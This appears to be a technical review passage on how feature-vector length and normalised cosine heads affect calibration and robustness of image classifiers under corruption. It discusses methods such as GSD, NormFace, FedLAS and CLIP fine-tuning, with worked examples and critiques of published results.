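$$\sqrt{3^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 3.03$$

Each such step makes the vector slightly longer. This holds only roughly, because training adjusts the network's weights rather than the vectors directly. Still, an image that resembles many training images should have its vector lengthened by more of these steps than an unusual image.

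*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) predicts this pattern from simulations and confirms it in SimCLR and SimSiam, two methods that train networks using cosine similarity, without labels. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, new CIFAR-10 images had slightly shorter vectors than the training images, and CIFAR-100 images had much shorter ones. Swapping the two datasets gave the same result.

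Of these studies, *A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning* (2022) comes closest to examining image damage. It compares the car photographs with the shortest and longest vectors. In many of the photographs with short vectors, cropping had removed characteristic parts of the car, or other objects covered it. The difference also appeared among photographs of the same class, so distinctive car designs do not explain it. But the comparison was made by eye on selected images, and the network's training had used the norm. None of these studies measures how the norm changes as noise, blur or fog becomes more severe.

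Scott and colleagues responded with a loss that uses the norm again. It treats each feature vector as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution over directions that is narrow for a long vector and wide for a short one. An image with a short vector therefore gets a less certain prediction.

### Classifying by angle and detecting by length

A developer can also keep the cosine head and use the norm only to detect bad inputs, much as T2FNorm does. Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, trained networks with a cosine head at a scale of 10 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100. They then scored each test image by

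$$\frac{\|z\|}{\text{MD}}$$

where MD is based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features lie from the nearest class mean relative to their usual variation. The researchers calculate this distance at several depths of the network and multiply the results. An image with a long feature vector and features typical of one class gets a high score.

A DenseNet with a cosine head, trained on CIFAR-10, had an average FPR95 of 1.5% over six collections of unknown images, compared with 3.6% for GRAM, the best earlier method in the comparison. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the values were 9.0% and 11.2%. In six comparisons with a standard head, the cosine head's accuracy ranged from 0.1 percentage points lower to 0.4 points higher.

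The combined score does not show how much the norm contributes, but Noh and colleagues measured the norm alone in another experiment. They blended CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers, and the average feature norm fell as the house number's share grew. A faint house number laid over a dog damages the picture of the dog, so this is some evidence that damage shortens the feature vectors of a cosine-trained network, though sensor noise may have a different effect.

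Their theoretical argument is weaker. They write the cosine as a fraction with the feature norm in the denominator, and the class probability as a fraction with the chance that the image is from the training distribution in the denominator. They conjecture that the two denominators are proportional. But equal fractions can have different denominators, as 1/2 and 3/6 do, so the cosines alone cannot determine what the norm represents.

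The researchers did not test calibration or corrupted images of known classes. A separate detection score also does not change the classifier's confidence, so a system that reports 0.98 for a foggy photograph will still report 0.98 unless the developer uses the norm to reject the photograph or adjust the confidence.

### How Geometric Sensitivity Decomposition works

GSD puts the norm to work inside the softmax. Tian and colleagues start from their hypothesis that ordinary training makes every feature vector long, including those of difficult images. They therefore split the feature norm into a part $r$ that depends on the image and a constant $C$ that is the same for all images. They split the angle to the true class in a similar way:

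$$\|z\| = r + C, \qquad |\theta| = |\Delta\theta| - |C_\theta|$$

The constant $C_\theta$ allows the image-dependent angle $\Delta\theta$ to be larger than the original one. If training has brought the original angle close to zero, $\Delta\theta$ is close to $C_\theta$, and both $\cos\theta$ and $\cos\Delta\theta / \cos C_\theta$ are close to 1. Replacing one with the other and writing $\alpha = \cos C_\theta$ and $\beta = C$ gives a new logit for class $k$:

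$$\ell_k = \|w_k\| \left(\frac{r + \beta}{\alpha}\right) \cos\Delta\theta_k$$

The expression in brackets is the effective norm. The small-angle assumption is rough, because in six ordinary ResNets the average cosine between training images and the vectors for their true classes was between 0.74 and 0.81, or angles of about 36 to 42 degrees. This weakens the derivation more than the method, because the network can learn new features that suit the new formula.

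In the new network, $r$ is the length of the feature vector. Training is standard except that it also learns $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with an added penalty that keeps $\alpha$ close to 1. $\beta$ is meant to supply the length needed to lower the loss on all images, so that $r$ can reflect differences between them. The loss does not guarantee this, because setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives a standard head without biases, and no term in the loss rewards shorter vectors for damaged images. Experiments are needed to show whether $r$ falls on such images.

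After training, the developer replaces $\beta$ with a new offset $\beta'$, tuned on clean validation images. Tian and colleagues tried choosing it by grid search for the lowest ECE and by gradient descent on the log probability of the true classes. Lowering the offset reduces small norms by a larger share than large ones, whereas raising the temperature reduces all norms by the same share. If a clean image has an effective norm of 30 and a noisy one 22, a temperature of 2 reduces them to 15 and 11, while lowering the offset by 15 (with $\alpha = 1$) reduces them to 15 and 7.

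The last step shrinks small norms further:

$$N = \frac{r}{\alpha} + \frac{\beta'}{\alpha}\left(1 - e^{-cr}\right)$$

For a large $r$, the exponential is close to zero and the image keeps nearly all of the offset. For a small $r$, it keeps little. The constant $c$ determines where this change happens, and the paper is inconsistent about its value. According to the text, the exponential should equal 0.1 when $r$ is one standard deviation $\sigma$ below the mean $\mu$ of clean validation images, which requires

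$$c = \frac{-\ln 0.1}{\mu - \sigma} \approx \frac{2.30}{\mu - \sigma}$$

The printed formula has $\ln 0.9$ instead of $\ln 0.1$, which makes $c$ about 22 times smaller. The exponential is then 0.9 at that point, so even a fairly typical clean image loses most of its offset.

An invented example shows the effect of each step. The clean image has $r = 10$, which is also the mean, and the noisy image has $r = 2$. The standard deviation is 2, $\alpha$ is 1, and retuning lowers the offset from 20 to 5. The noisy image has cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 with three class vectors of length 1.

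| Stage | Effective norm, clean | Effective norm, noisy | Confidence on the noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 30 | 22 | 0.89 |
| After retuning the offset | 15 | 7 | 0.57 |
| After the last step, $c$ from the text | 14.7 | 4.2 | 0.48 |
| After the last step, $c$ as printed | 10.6 | 2.1 | 0.41 |

The two values of $c$ give clearly different effective norms, so anyone who reimplements GSD should check the released code for the value that produced the published results.

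None of these steps changes the predicted class as long as the effective norm is positive, because that norm multiplies all the logits of an image equally. GSD can change accuracy only through the retraining.

### Results on corrupted CIFAR images

Tian and colleagues compared GSD with two other methods that need only one network and one pass per image. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) scores each class by the distance from an image's features to a learned centre for that class. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the head with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Both methods also constrain the earlier layers so that clearly different images do not get the same features.

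The table shows results from 2021 for wide residual networks, averaged over ten training runs. The figures for the other methods come from the SNGP paper.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy, CIFAR-100-C | ECE, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 72.9% | 0.153 | 50.5% | 0.239 |
| DUQ | 71.6% | 0.183 | 50.4% | 0.281 |
| SNGP | 74.6% | 0.090 | 49.0% | 0.117 |
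| Ensemble | 77.9% | 0.087 | 54.1% | 0.138 |
| GSD, offset from grid search | 74.9% | 0.067 | 49.8% | 0.081 |
| GSD, offset from gradient descent | 74.9% | 0.085 | 49.8% | 0.088 |

GSD has the lowest ECE on both datasets, and its accuracy is within about 2 points of the plain network's. On CIFAR-10-C, its advantage depends on how the developer chooses the offset. With gradient descent, its ECE is about the same as the ensemble's. On clean CIFAR-10 images, gradient descent gave an ECE of 0.008, compared with 0.018 for the grid search, which is odd because only the grid search minimised ECE on clean validation images.

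The comparison also favours GSD because its offset was fitted to validation images, whereas the plain network has no temperature scaling. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, temperature scaling alone more than halved the median ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Some of GSD's improvement may therefore come from fitting the overall confidence on clean images rather than from a more responsive norm.

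GSD appears to help most when the damage is severe. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lowered ECE from 0.102 to 0.040 at severity 1 and from 0.293 to 0.106 at severity 5, where an ensemble had 0.184. On CIFAR-100 at severity 5, GSD and the ensemble were almost equal, at 0.145 and 0.149.

In eight comparisons with ResNets of 34 to 152 layers on corrupted CIFAR images, GSD lowered ECE every time, but accuracy fell by about 5 points in two of them. GSD was less effective on other kinds of shift. When Tian and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 350 degrees, it reduced a ResNet-18's ECE only from 0.420 to 0.323. For a small network on rotated handwritten digits, ECE went from 0.43 to 0.42.

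The most direct evidence for the proposed mechanism is that the retrained network's average feature norm was lower for corruption types on which its accuracy was lower. Tian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9, although calculating it from their published values gives about 0.83. Both figures are high, but they describe averages over whole corruption types. The average norm may be smaller under glass blur than under a brightness change without the norm indicating which of two blurred images the network will misclassify.

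### Why removing the norm after training fails

In an ablation, Tian and colleagues took a trained network and divided every feature vector by its length before the head. Accuracy stayed the same, but ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.893 because the network became extremely underconfident without a scale for its softmax. The result mainly confirms that softmax needs a scale, so it is not strong evidence for keeping the norm.

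The printed numbers also show that its head had many more than ten outputs. A ten-class classifier always gives its top class a probability of at least 0.1, so underconfidence could produce an ECE of 0.893 only if accuracy were above 99%. The average entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, was 4.54, but the maximum for ten classes is 2.30.

The ablation does not test a cosine head, because a cosine head learns its features with a scale in place. Giving every image the average feature norm of clean images would be a fairer test, even without retraining. It would keep the overall level of confidence and remove only the differences in feature norm between images.

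### Assigning noise to the norm and new classes to the angle

The follow-up by Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*, gives the norm and the angle separate roles. The researchers measure how far the predicted probabilities are from a uniform guess, and show that this distance is close to

$$\|z\| \left(\max_k s_k - \text{average of } s_k\right), \qquad s_k = \|w_k\|\cos\theta_k$$

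For $M$ classes, the distance (a KL divergence) never exceeds this product and is at most $\ln M$ below it. With three classes, a norm of 50 and scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the product is 5 and the distance is 3.9. The researchers propose using the norm to detect changes in style, such as noise, and the bracketed term to detect changes in content, such as an unknown class. They also replace GSD's two learned constants with small networks.

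The algebra shows that the norm and the cosine both affect confidence, but it doesn't show that noise changes only the norm. The researchers base that claim on the intuition that noisy images should activate a network more weakly. But Gaussian noise mainly lowered the cosines and hardly changed the average norm in the ordinary CIFAR-100 network from the earlier GSD paper. The proposed division may suit a network retrained with GSD better than an ordinary one.

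*GEODE* instead trains the norm to depend on the angle. During training, it creates artificial outliers by shuffling each feature entry between the images in a batch. It then pushes the length of each outlier towards

$$0.2 \, s^2 \, \bar{r}$$

where $s$ is the outlier's cosine with the nearest class mean and $\bar{r}$ is the average norm of known images. An outlier with a cosine of 0.9 gets a target of about 16% of the usual length, and one with a cosine of 0.1 gets 0.2%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for similar unknown classes rose from 0.876 to 0.923 with the energy score. It fell from 0.906 to 0.890 with a score based on distance to the nearest training images. These results concern only detection, so they do not show whether a norm trained in this way would give sensible confidence on a blurred dog.

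### Using the norm to soften labels

Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, use the norm to adjust label smoothing, a common way to reduce overconfidence during training. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the true class and shares the difference among all classes. With ten classes and a strength of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. FedLAS gives every training image its own strength:

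$$a_i = 2a \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\pm\, b\, n_i)$$

Here $a$ is the usual strength, $b$ sets the sensitivity, and $n_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the image's L1 norm exceeds a running average. The sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so the strength stays between 0 and $2a$. A small extra network uses the logits to choose the sign. A plus sign gives images with longer vectors more smoothing, to counter overconfidence, and a minus sign gives them less. For example, with $a = 0.05$, $b = 4$ and $n_i = 0.5$, the strength is 0.088 with a plus sign and 0.012 with a minus sign.

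The researchers combined this with ordinary label smoothing and with a margin version, which penalises the network only when the top logit is too far above another. The table shows the ECE on clean test images. The researchers applied temperature scaling to the network trained with cross-entropy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.129 |
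| Label smoothing | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| Label smoothing with FedLAS | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Margin smoothing | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Margin smoothing with FedLAS | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.031 |

FedLAS improves calibration in five of the six pairs and changes average accuracy by less than 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling gives a lower ECE than any of the smoothing methods. Bahavan and colleagues found that smoothing made unknown classes harder to detect and that FedLAS partly reversed this. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, FedLAS raised margin smoothing's AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 0.772 to 0.842.

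These results suggest that the norm contains useful information about individual training images. They do not show that it responds correctly to damage, because the experiments did not include corrupted images. FedLAS also uses its special norm calculation only during training, so at test time the feature norm affects the logits as it does in any standard classifier.

### When to keep the norm

The norm is not a reliable warning in every network. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports that typical images tend to have longer vectors, with correlations that range in size from 0.66 to 0.09. But in four tests with images from other datasets, the AUROC of the raw norm was 0.159, 0.769, 0.367 and 0.508. An AUROC of 0.159 separates familiar from unfamiliar images as well as 0.841 would, but in the opposite direction. The rule "reject images with short vectors" would therefore work in one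 of these settings and reject mostly familiar images in another. In the last setting, the norm was barely better than chance.

Developers can check their own network by corrupting labelled images at several severities and comparing changes in the feature norm with changes in accuracy.

| Effect of damage on the feature norm | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| Lengthens it | Discard it and fit the scale of a cosine head |
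| Hardly changes it | Discard it, or retrain with GSD to make it respond |
| Shortens it roughly as much as calibration requires | Keep it in the softmax |
| Shortens it, but too little to correct confidence | Use GSD, or classify by angle and use the norm as a separate warning score |

The check should cover each type of damage separately. In the age-estimation network of Kang and colleagues, blur shortened the feature vectors and impulse noise lengthened them. If a classifier behaved the same way, keeping the norm would lower its confidence on blurred images and raise it on noisy ones, and an average over both could hide the rise. If LayerNorm comes directly before the head, the developer may have to measure the norm before that layer.

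## Do normalised heads help on corrupted images and in field data?

On corrupted ImageNet photographs, networks with normalised heads made slightly fewer mistakes than a network with a standard head, but they also made fewer on clean photographs. On malaria cells from another laboratory, an apparent gain of 7 percentage points shrank to less than the variation between training runs once the researchers split their training data properly. Neither study measured expected calibration error (ECE). Most of the evidence on calibration comes from image-text models such as CLIP, which classify by scaled cosine. These models can be well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of images if the scale is well chosen, but fine-tuning often makes them overconfident, even when their confidence does not depend on the length of any vector.

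### Two normalised losses on ImageNet-C

A fair test changes the head or the loss and little else. VI-EDL, for example, detected noisy images well, but it combined a cosine layer with a new penalty. Koromilas and colleagues trained the same network, a ResNet-50, on clean ImageNet photographs with five different losses and then tested it on ImageNet-C. One of the losses was NormFace, the plain cosine head, and two were their own variants of it, NTCE and NONL. For image $i$ in a batch of $M$ images, the NTCE loss is

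$$L_{\text{NTCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat{w}_y \cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\hat{w}_y \cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

where $u_i$ and $\hat{w}_y$ are the feature vector and the vector of the true class, each divided by its length, and $1/\tau$ is the scale. The sum runs over the images in the batch, whereas in NormFace it runs over the classes. NONL uses the same formula but leaves all images of class $y$ out of the sum.

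Suppose a batch contains two dogs, a cat and a horse, whose cosines with the dog vector are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and $\tau$ is 0.2. For the first dog, the NTCE fraction is 90.0/147.3, or 0.61. More than a third of the denominator comes from the second dog, so the network could lower this loss by turning the second dog's features away from the dog vector, the opposite of what it should learn. NONL removes this conflict by keeping only the cat and the horse in the denominator, which makes the fraction 90.0/2.65, or 34.

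The table shows the error on clean photographs and the mean corruption error. The mean corruption error is a network's error as a percentage of that of AlexNet, an early image classifier, averaged over 15 types of corruption.

| Loss | Clean error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 25.0% | 80.1 |
| Fixed, evenly spaced class vectors | 24.6% | 79.2 |
| NormFace | 23.6% | 77.8 |
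| NTCE | 23.3% | 77.6 |
| NONL | 23.5% | 77.8 |

NormFace alone provides almost all of the improvement, so the new comparisons in NTCE and NONL add little on corrupted images. Compared with cross-entropy, NormFace reduced the clean error by about 6% and the corruption error by about 3%, so it may have produced a better classifier overall, without special resistance to corruption.

With NormFace, the corruption error fell by 1 or 2 points for the three kinds of noise and by 3 or 4 points for snow, frost and fog, but did not change for defocus blur or JPEG compression. The gain must come mainly from the features the network learned, because a longer feature vector seldom changes the predicted class. These results therefore don't show that noise had inflated the feature norm.

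The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Each ImageNet result comes from a single training run, which took about 200 hours of GPU time. On CIFAR-100, where the researchers trained each network five times, NormFace averaged 72.3% accuracy and cross-entropy 72.2%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. NONL reached 73.4%, a clearer gain. On ImageNet, NONL was more accurate than cross-entropy only with batches larger than 2,048 photographs. At 2,048, it was less accurate (75.0% against 75.4%).

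Field data often contain far more examples of some classes than others, which can be a problem for a head without biases. Koromilas and colleagues tested this with training sets in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, unbalanced | CIFAR-100, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| NormFace | 74.3% | 35.9% |
| NTCE | 77.3% | 39.0% |
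| NONL | 76.3% | 40.0% |

The plain cosine head was more accurate than cross-entropy with ten classes and less accurate with a hundred. The two new losses beat cross-entropy on both datasets.

The researchers measured neither calibration on clean or corrupted images nor the detection of unknown classes. There is no reason to expect calibrated confidence from NONL in particular, because its fraction can be far above 1, as in the example, and so is not a probability. A developer who wants probabilities from such a network should fit the scale afterwards.

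### A gain that disappeared on malaria slides

Hou, He and colleagues (2026), in *MalariaNet*, changed even less between the versions they compared. Their network decides whether a red blood cell in a stained blood smear contains a malaria parasite, and it is small enough to run on a microcontroller. In one version, they replaced only the final layer with two learned prototypes, for infected and uninfected cells, and a learned scale, which reduced the parameter count from 21,085 to 21,083.

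Both versions of the classifier, with and without the cosine head, were trained on a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which contains 27,558 images of single cells from about 200 slides. They were then tested, without further training, on 5,452 cells from another laboratory. The cosine head seemed to raise accuracy on those cells from 63.79% to 70.82%.

Researchers usually divide the NIH images at random into training, validation and test sets, so cells from the same slide end up in all three. These cells share their stain, lighting, focus and background, which makes the test cells easier to classify than cells from a new patient. Hou and colleagues therefore assigned all the cells from each slide to a single set and retrained both versions three times each.

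| Split of the NIH images | Head | Accuracy, NIH | Accuracy, other laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, by cell | Ordinary | 97.06% | 63.79% |
| Random, by cell | Cosine | 96.65% | 70.82% |
| By slide | Ordinary | 95.61% | 53.23% |
| By slide | Cosine | 95.69% | 55.04% |

With the slide-based split, the gain on the other laboratory's cells was only 1.8 points. The standard deviation between runs was about 5.5 points, and in at least one run the cosine head did worse than the ordinary one.

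The other laboratory's cells never shared slides with the training data, so the leak cannot have raised those scores directly, but it could have affected them through training. Under the random split, for example, the validation cells used to decide when to stop training came from slides the network was learning from. The slide-based split also left only about 140 slides for training, which may be why both versions did worse on the other laboratory's cells. Hou and colleagues attribute the false gain to the leak, but their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. They also don't report how much the 63.79% varied between runs, so chance may have contributed.

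The external test was too hard to reveal much about the heads. Of the 5,452 cells, 3,000 were uninfected, so a classifier that labelled every cell uninfected would be 55.0% accurate, the same as the cosine head. The ordinary head made the opposite mistake, recognising 96.4% of the infected cells but labelling 82% of the uninfected ones as infected. The test cells came from a new laboratory and contained *Plasmodium vivax*, whereas the network had been trained on *Plasmodium falciparum*.

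The ordinary version reached 79.5% on *falciparum* cells from a third laboratory. That dataset would provide a fairer comparison, but the researchers did not report the cosine version's result on it. They tested only the ordinary version on simulated colour casts, noise, blur and low resolution, which reduced its accuracy from 95.6% to 73.8%.

The same leak can occur in any medical dataset with several images per patient or slide. Four other design choices in MalariaNet each seemed to add 0.37 to 0.78 points under the random split, but none had a clear effect under the slide-based split. A claim that a cosine head improves medical classification is therefore weak unless the researchers split the data by patient or slide and the gain exceeds the variation between training runs. The blood-cell results for VI-EDL need the same check.

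### CLIP as a natural test

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses one network to turn images into vectors and another to do the same for text. Training on pairs of images and captions makes matching vectors point in similar directions. To classify photographs, a developer writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and uses the phrase's vector as the class prototype. CLIP multiplies the cosines between image and text vectors by a learned scale and applies a softmax, just as a cosine head does. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images for the task.

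CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in many ways besides its head, notably its enormous training set, so good calibration would not show that the cosine is responsible. Poor calibration, however, shows that ignoring vector length is not enough to prevent it.

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared the calibration of 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet and six shifted datasets, including sketches, artistic renditions and photographs that are unusually hard to classify. The CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the classifiers, and those trained on LAION-80M, a set of 80 million captioned images, were clearly worse. CLIP's reputation for good calibration came mainly from models trained on a different collection. An earlier study, *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference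 of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), had also found CLIP generally miscalibrated and improved its calibration with a single temperature.

Temperature scaling changed the ranking in the larger comparison too. After Tu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on half of the ImageNet validation images, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than the other classifiers, both on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets. On ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs, scaling reduced the calibration error of CLIP models but not of the others.

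CLIP did better in these calibration tests than ordinary networks did on corrupted images, where a temperature fitted on clean images often worked less well as the damage increased. But the CLIP tests did not include synthetic noise, blur or fog. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Bao and colleagues that such corruptions make CLIP's image vectors more alike, both within and between classes, and that the effect grows with severity. The cosines then contain less information about the class. Confidence should therefore fall, unless the vectors gather in a direction that favours one class, but the finding does not show whether it falls as far as accuracy.

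Models' ability to detect unknown classes did not track their calibration. Among CLIP models trained on the same source of data, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were also better at detecting unknown classes. Tu and colleagues found that, for fine-tuned models, an extra round of training on ImageNet-12K, a larger dataset, improved detection but not calibration.

### Why fine-tuning makes CLIP overconfident

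Developers often use a few labelled images to adapt CLIP to a task. In *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) adapted CLIP with 16 ImageNet photographs per class and tested the adapted models on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Among the methods they tested, CoOp learns the wording of the prompt as a set of vectors, TaskRes adds a learned correction to each text vector, and CLIP-Adapter adds small trained layers after the encoder. The table gives averages over the four datasets for a CLIP model with a vision transformer.

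| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after restoring the logit range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.2% | 0.048 | Not needed |
| CoOp | 58.4% | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| TaskRes | 58.0% | 0.075 | 0.062 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 50.6% | 0.078 | 0.044 |

All three methods increased the calibration error, and two of them slightly improved accuracy. CoOp is the most informative case because it leaves the image vectors unchanged and, with all vectors normalised, changes only the direction of the class prototypes. Its higher calibration error must therefore come from the angles between the image vectors and the prototypes.

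LogitNorm is based on the idea that overconfidence comes from the growing length of the logit vector. Murugesan and colleagues argue that in adapted CLIP models it comes from the logit range, the difference between the highest and lowest logit. Adding the same positive number to a set of positive logits makes the vector longer but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Multiplying all logits by a number above 1 widens the range and raises confidence.

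Suppose fine-tuning changes a photograph's cosines with three prototypes from 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20 to 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. At a scale of 100, the length of the logit vector falls from 38.8 to 26.9, but the range of the logits doubles from 5 to 10 and confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.99. In the study's measurements, the adapted models also had shorter logit vectors, wider ranges and worse calibration.

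The range of the logits is only a rough guide to confidence, though, because confidence depends mostly on how far the largest logit is above the next largest ones. The logits 10, 10 and 0 have the same range as 10, 0 and 0, but the confidence is 0.50 in the first case and almost 1 in the second.

To correct the confidence, the researchers rescale each image's logits so that their range matches the original CLIP's range for that image. This amounts to using a separate temperature for each image, needs no labelled data and never changes the predicted class. It lowered the ECE for all three methods in the table, although TaskRes remained worse calibrated than zero-shot CLIP.

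Test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt for each new image, had a larger effect. It learns without labels by concentrating the predicted probabilities on fewer classes, so overconfidence is unsurprising. Over 11 datasets, it raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 CLIP model from 56.0% to 58.0% and its ECE from 0.050 to 0.113. Restoring the range reduced the ECE only to 0.093.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, used MaPLe, a method that learns prompts for both the image and the text network, to fine-tune CLIP to recognise car models, and tracked calibration during training. At first, accuracy rose and ECE fell. Accuracy on the training classes then levelled off, but the logits kept moving away from those of the original CLIP, and ECE began to rise. On car models outside the training set, ECE rose more clearly and accuracy eventually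 declined. Ordinary networks behave similarly while their weight norms grow, but CLIP's logits are scaled cosines, which don't depend on vector length, so longer vectors cannot explain the change here.

The researchers use the distance from the original CLIP to correct each image's confidence. They calculate $z$, the average absolute difference between the fine-tuned and original logits, and multiply the fine-tuned logits by

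$$\gamma = \alpha e^{-kz}$$

where $\alpha$ and $k$ are fixed numbers. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $k = 2$, for example, an image whose logits have not moved gets a factor of 1.5, and one with $z = 0.5$ gets 0.55. Larger changes therefore lead to lower confidence. The method improved calibration across 11 datasets and five ways of fine-tuning, but it requires running both models on every image.

A correction for each image is useful because fine-tuning can cause opposite errors in the same model. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that prompt tuning makes CLIP underconfident on the classes it was tuned on and overconfident on new ones. A single scale cannot correct both errors. Tu and colleagues also found that temperature scaling restored good calibration after some kinds of fine-tuning but not others. One method, FLYP, remained overconfident although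 it fine-tunes CLIP with the same type of loss used in its original training.

### Noise designed to cause errors

Adversarial attacks are a harder test than random sensor noise. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) argues that a cosine head behaves much like a linear one under such attacks. If so, normalisation alone should offer little protection. Wang recommends scoring each class by the Euclidean distance to its prototype, because the same disturbance to the features usually changes a distance by a smaller percentage than it changes a dot product.

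However, a prediction can change even when the scores change by only a small percentage, because it depends on the differences between them. Choosing the nearest prototype is also equivalent to using a linear head with particular biases, so if a distance head is more robust, it must be because of the prototypes and features it learns, or because it is harder to attack.

In Wang's experiments, a plain distance head reduced accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 58.3% to 55.1%. A hybrid that combines average class prototypes with prototypes based on a linear head's predictions for the current batch worked better. Adding it to networks already trained to resist attacks raised accuracy under attack by 0.4 to 5.6 points, but usually lowered clean accuracy, by 1.1 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10.

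Wang also warns that the hybrid can appear more robust than it is. Its prototypes can change abruptly when a prediction changes, which makes gradient-based attacks less reliable. The evaluation therefore included attacks developed on smoother substitute models and attacks that do not use gradients, but it did not cover calibration or ordinary sensor noise.

### When a normalised head should help

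A normalised head should help when corruption lengthens the feature vector without changing its direction. In the extreme case that Hein and colleagues' ReLU theorem describes, a standard head's confidence tends to 1, while a cosine head's confidence would settle at a value that depends on its scale factor and the angles between the feature vector and the class weights.

A normalised head has less to correct in a network like the one Tian and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, where Gaussian noise mainly lowered the cosines. If corruption shortens the feature vectors, a method that keeps the norm, such as GSD, may work better.

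The scale also has to suit the task. With one of the losses that Koromilas and colleagues tested, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from about 72% at a scale of 5 to 28% at a scale of 1. A poor scale applied after training harms only the confidence. When Murugesan and colleagues halved the restored logit range of a ResNet-50 CLIP model adapted with CoOp, its ECE on the shifted ImageNet sets rose from 0.078 to 0.244, and at a quarter of the range it was 0.377.

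A normalised head should not help when damage turns the features towards a wrong class. Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, address a version of this problem in CLIP, whose image vectors drift away from the text vectors on unfamiliar kinds of images. They group the new images by similarity and subtract from each image vector a weighted average of the group centres. If $c$ is the vector they subtract and $t_k$ is the text vector for class $k$, the dot product becomes

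$$(z - c)\cdot t_k = z \cdot t_k - c \cdot t_k$$

The last term differs between classes, so the subtraction, unlike dividing $z$ by its length, can change the prediction. For images with the same $c$, this term works like a set of class biases, which a cosine head lacks. Together with a correction for classes that CLIP predicts too often, the method raised average accuracy on other datasets by 4.13 points with a vision transformer and 5.07 points with a ResNet-50.

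When noise turns the features of a network with batch normalisation, recalculating the statistics is likewise a more direct remedy than normalising the length.
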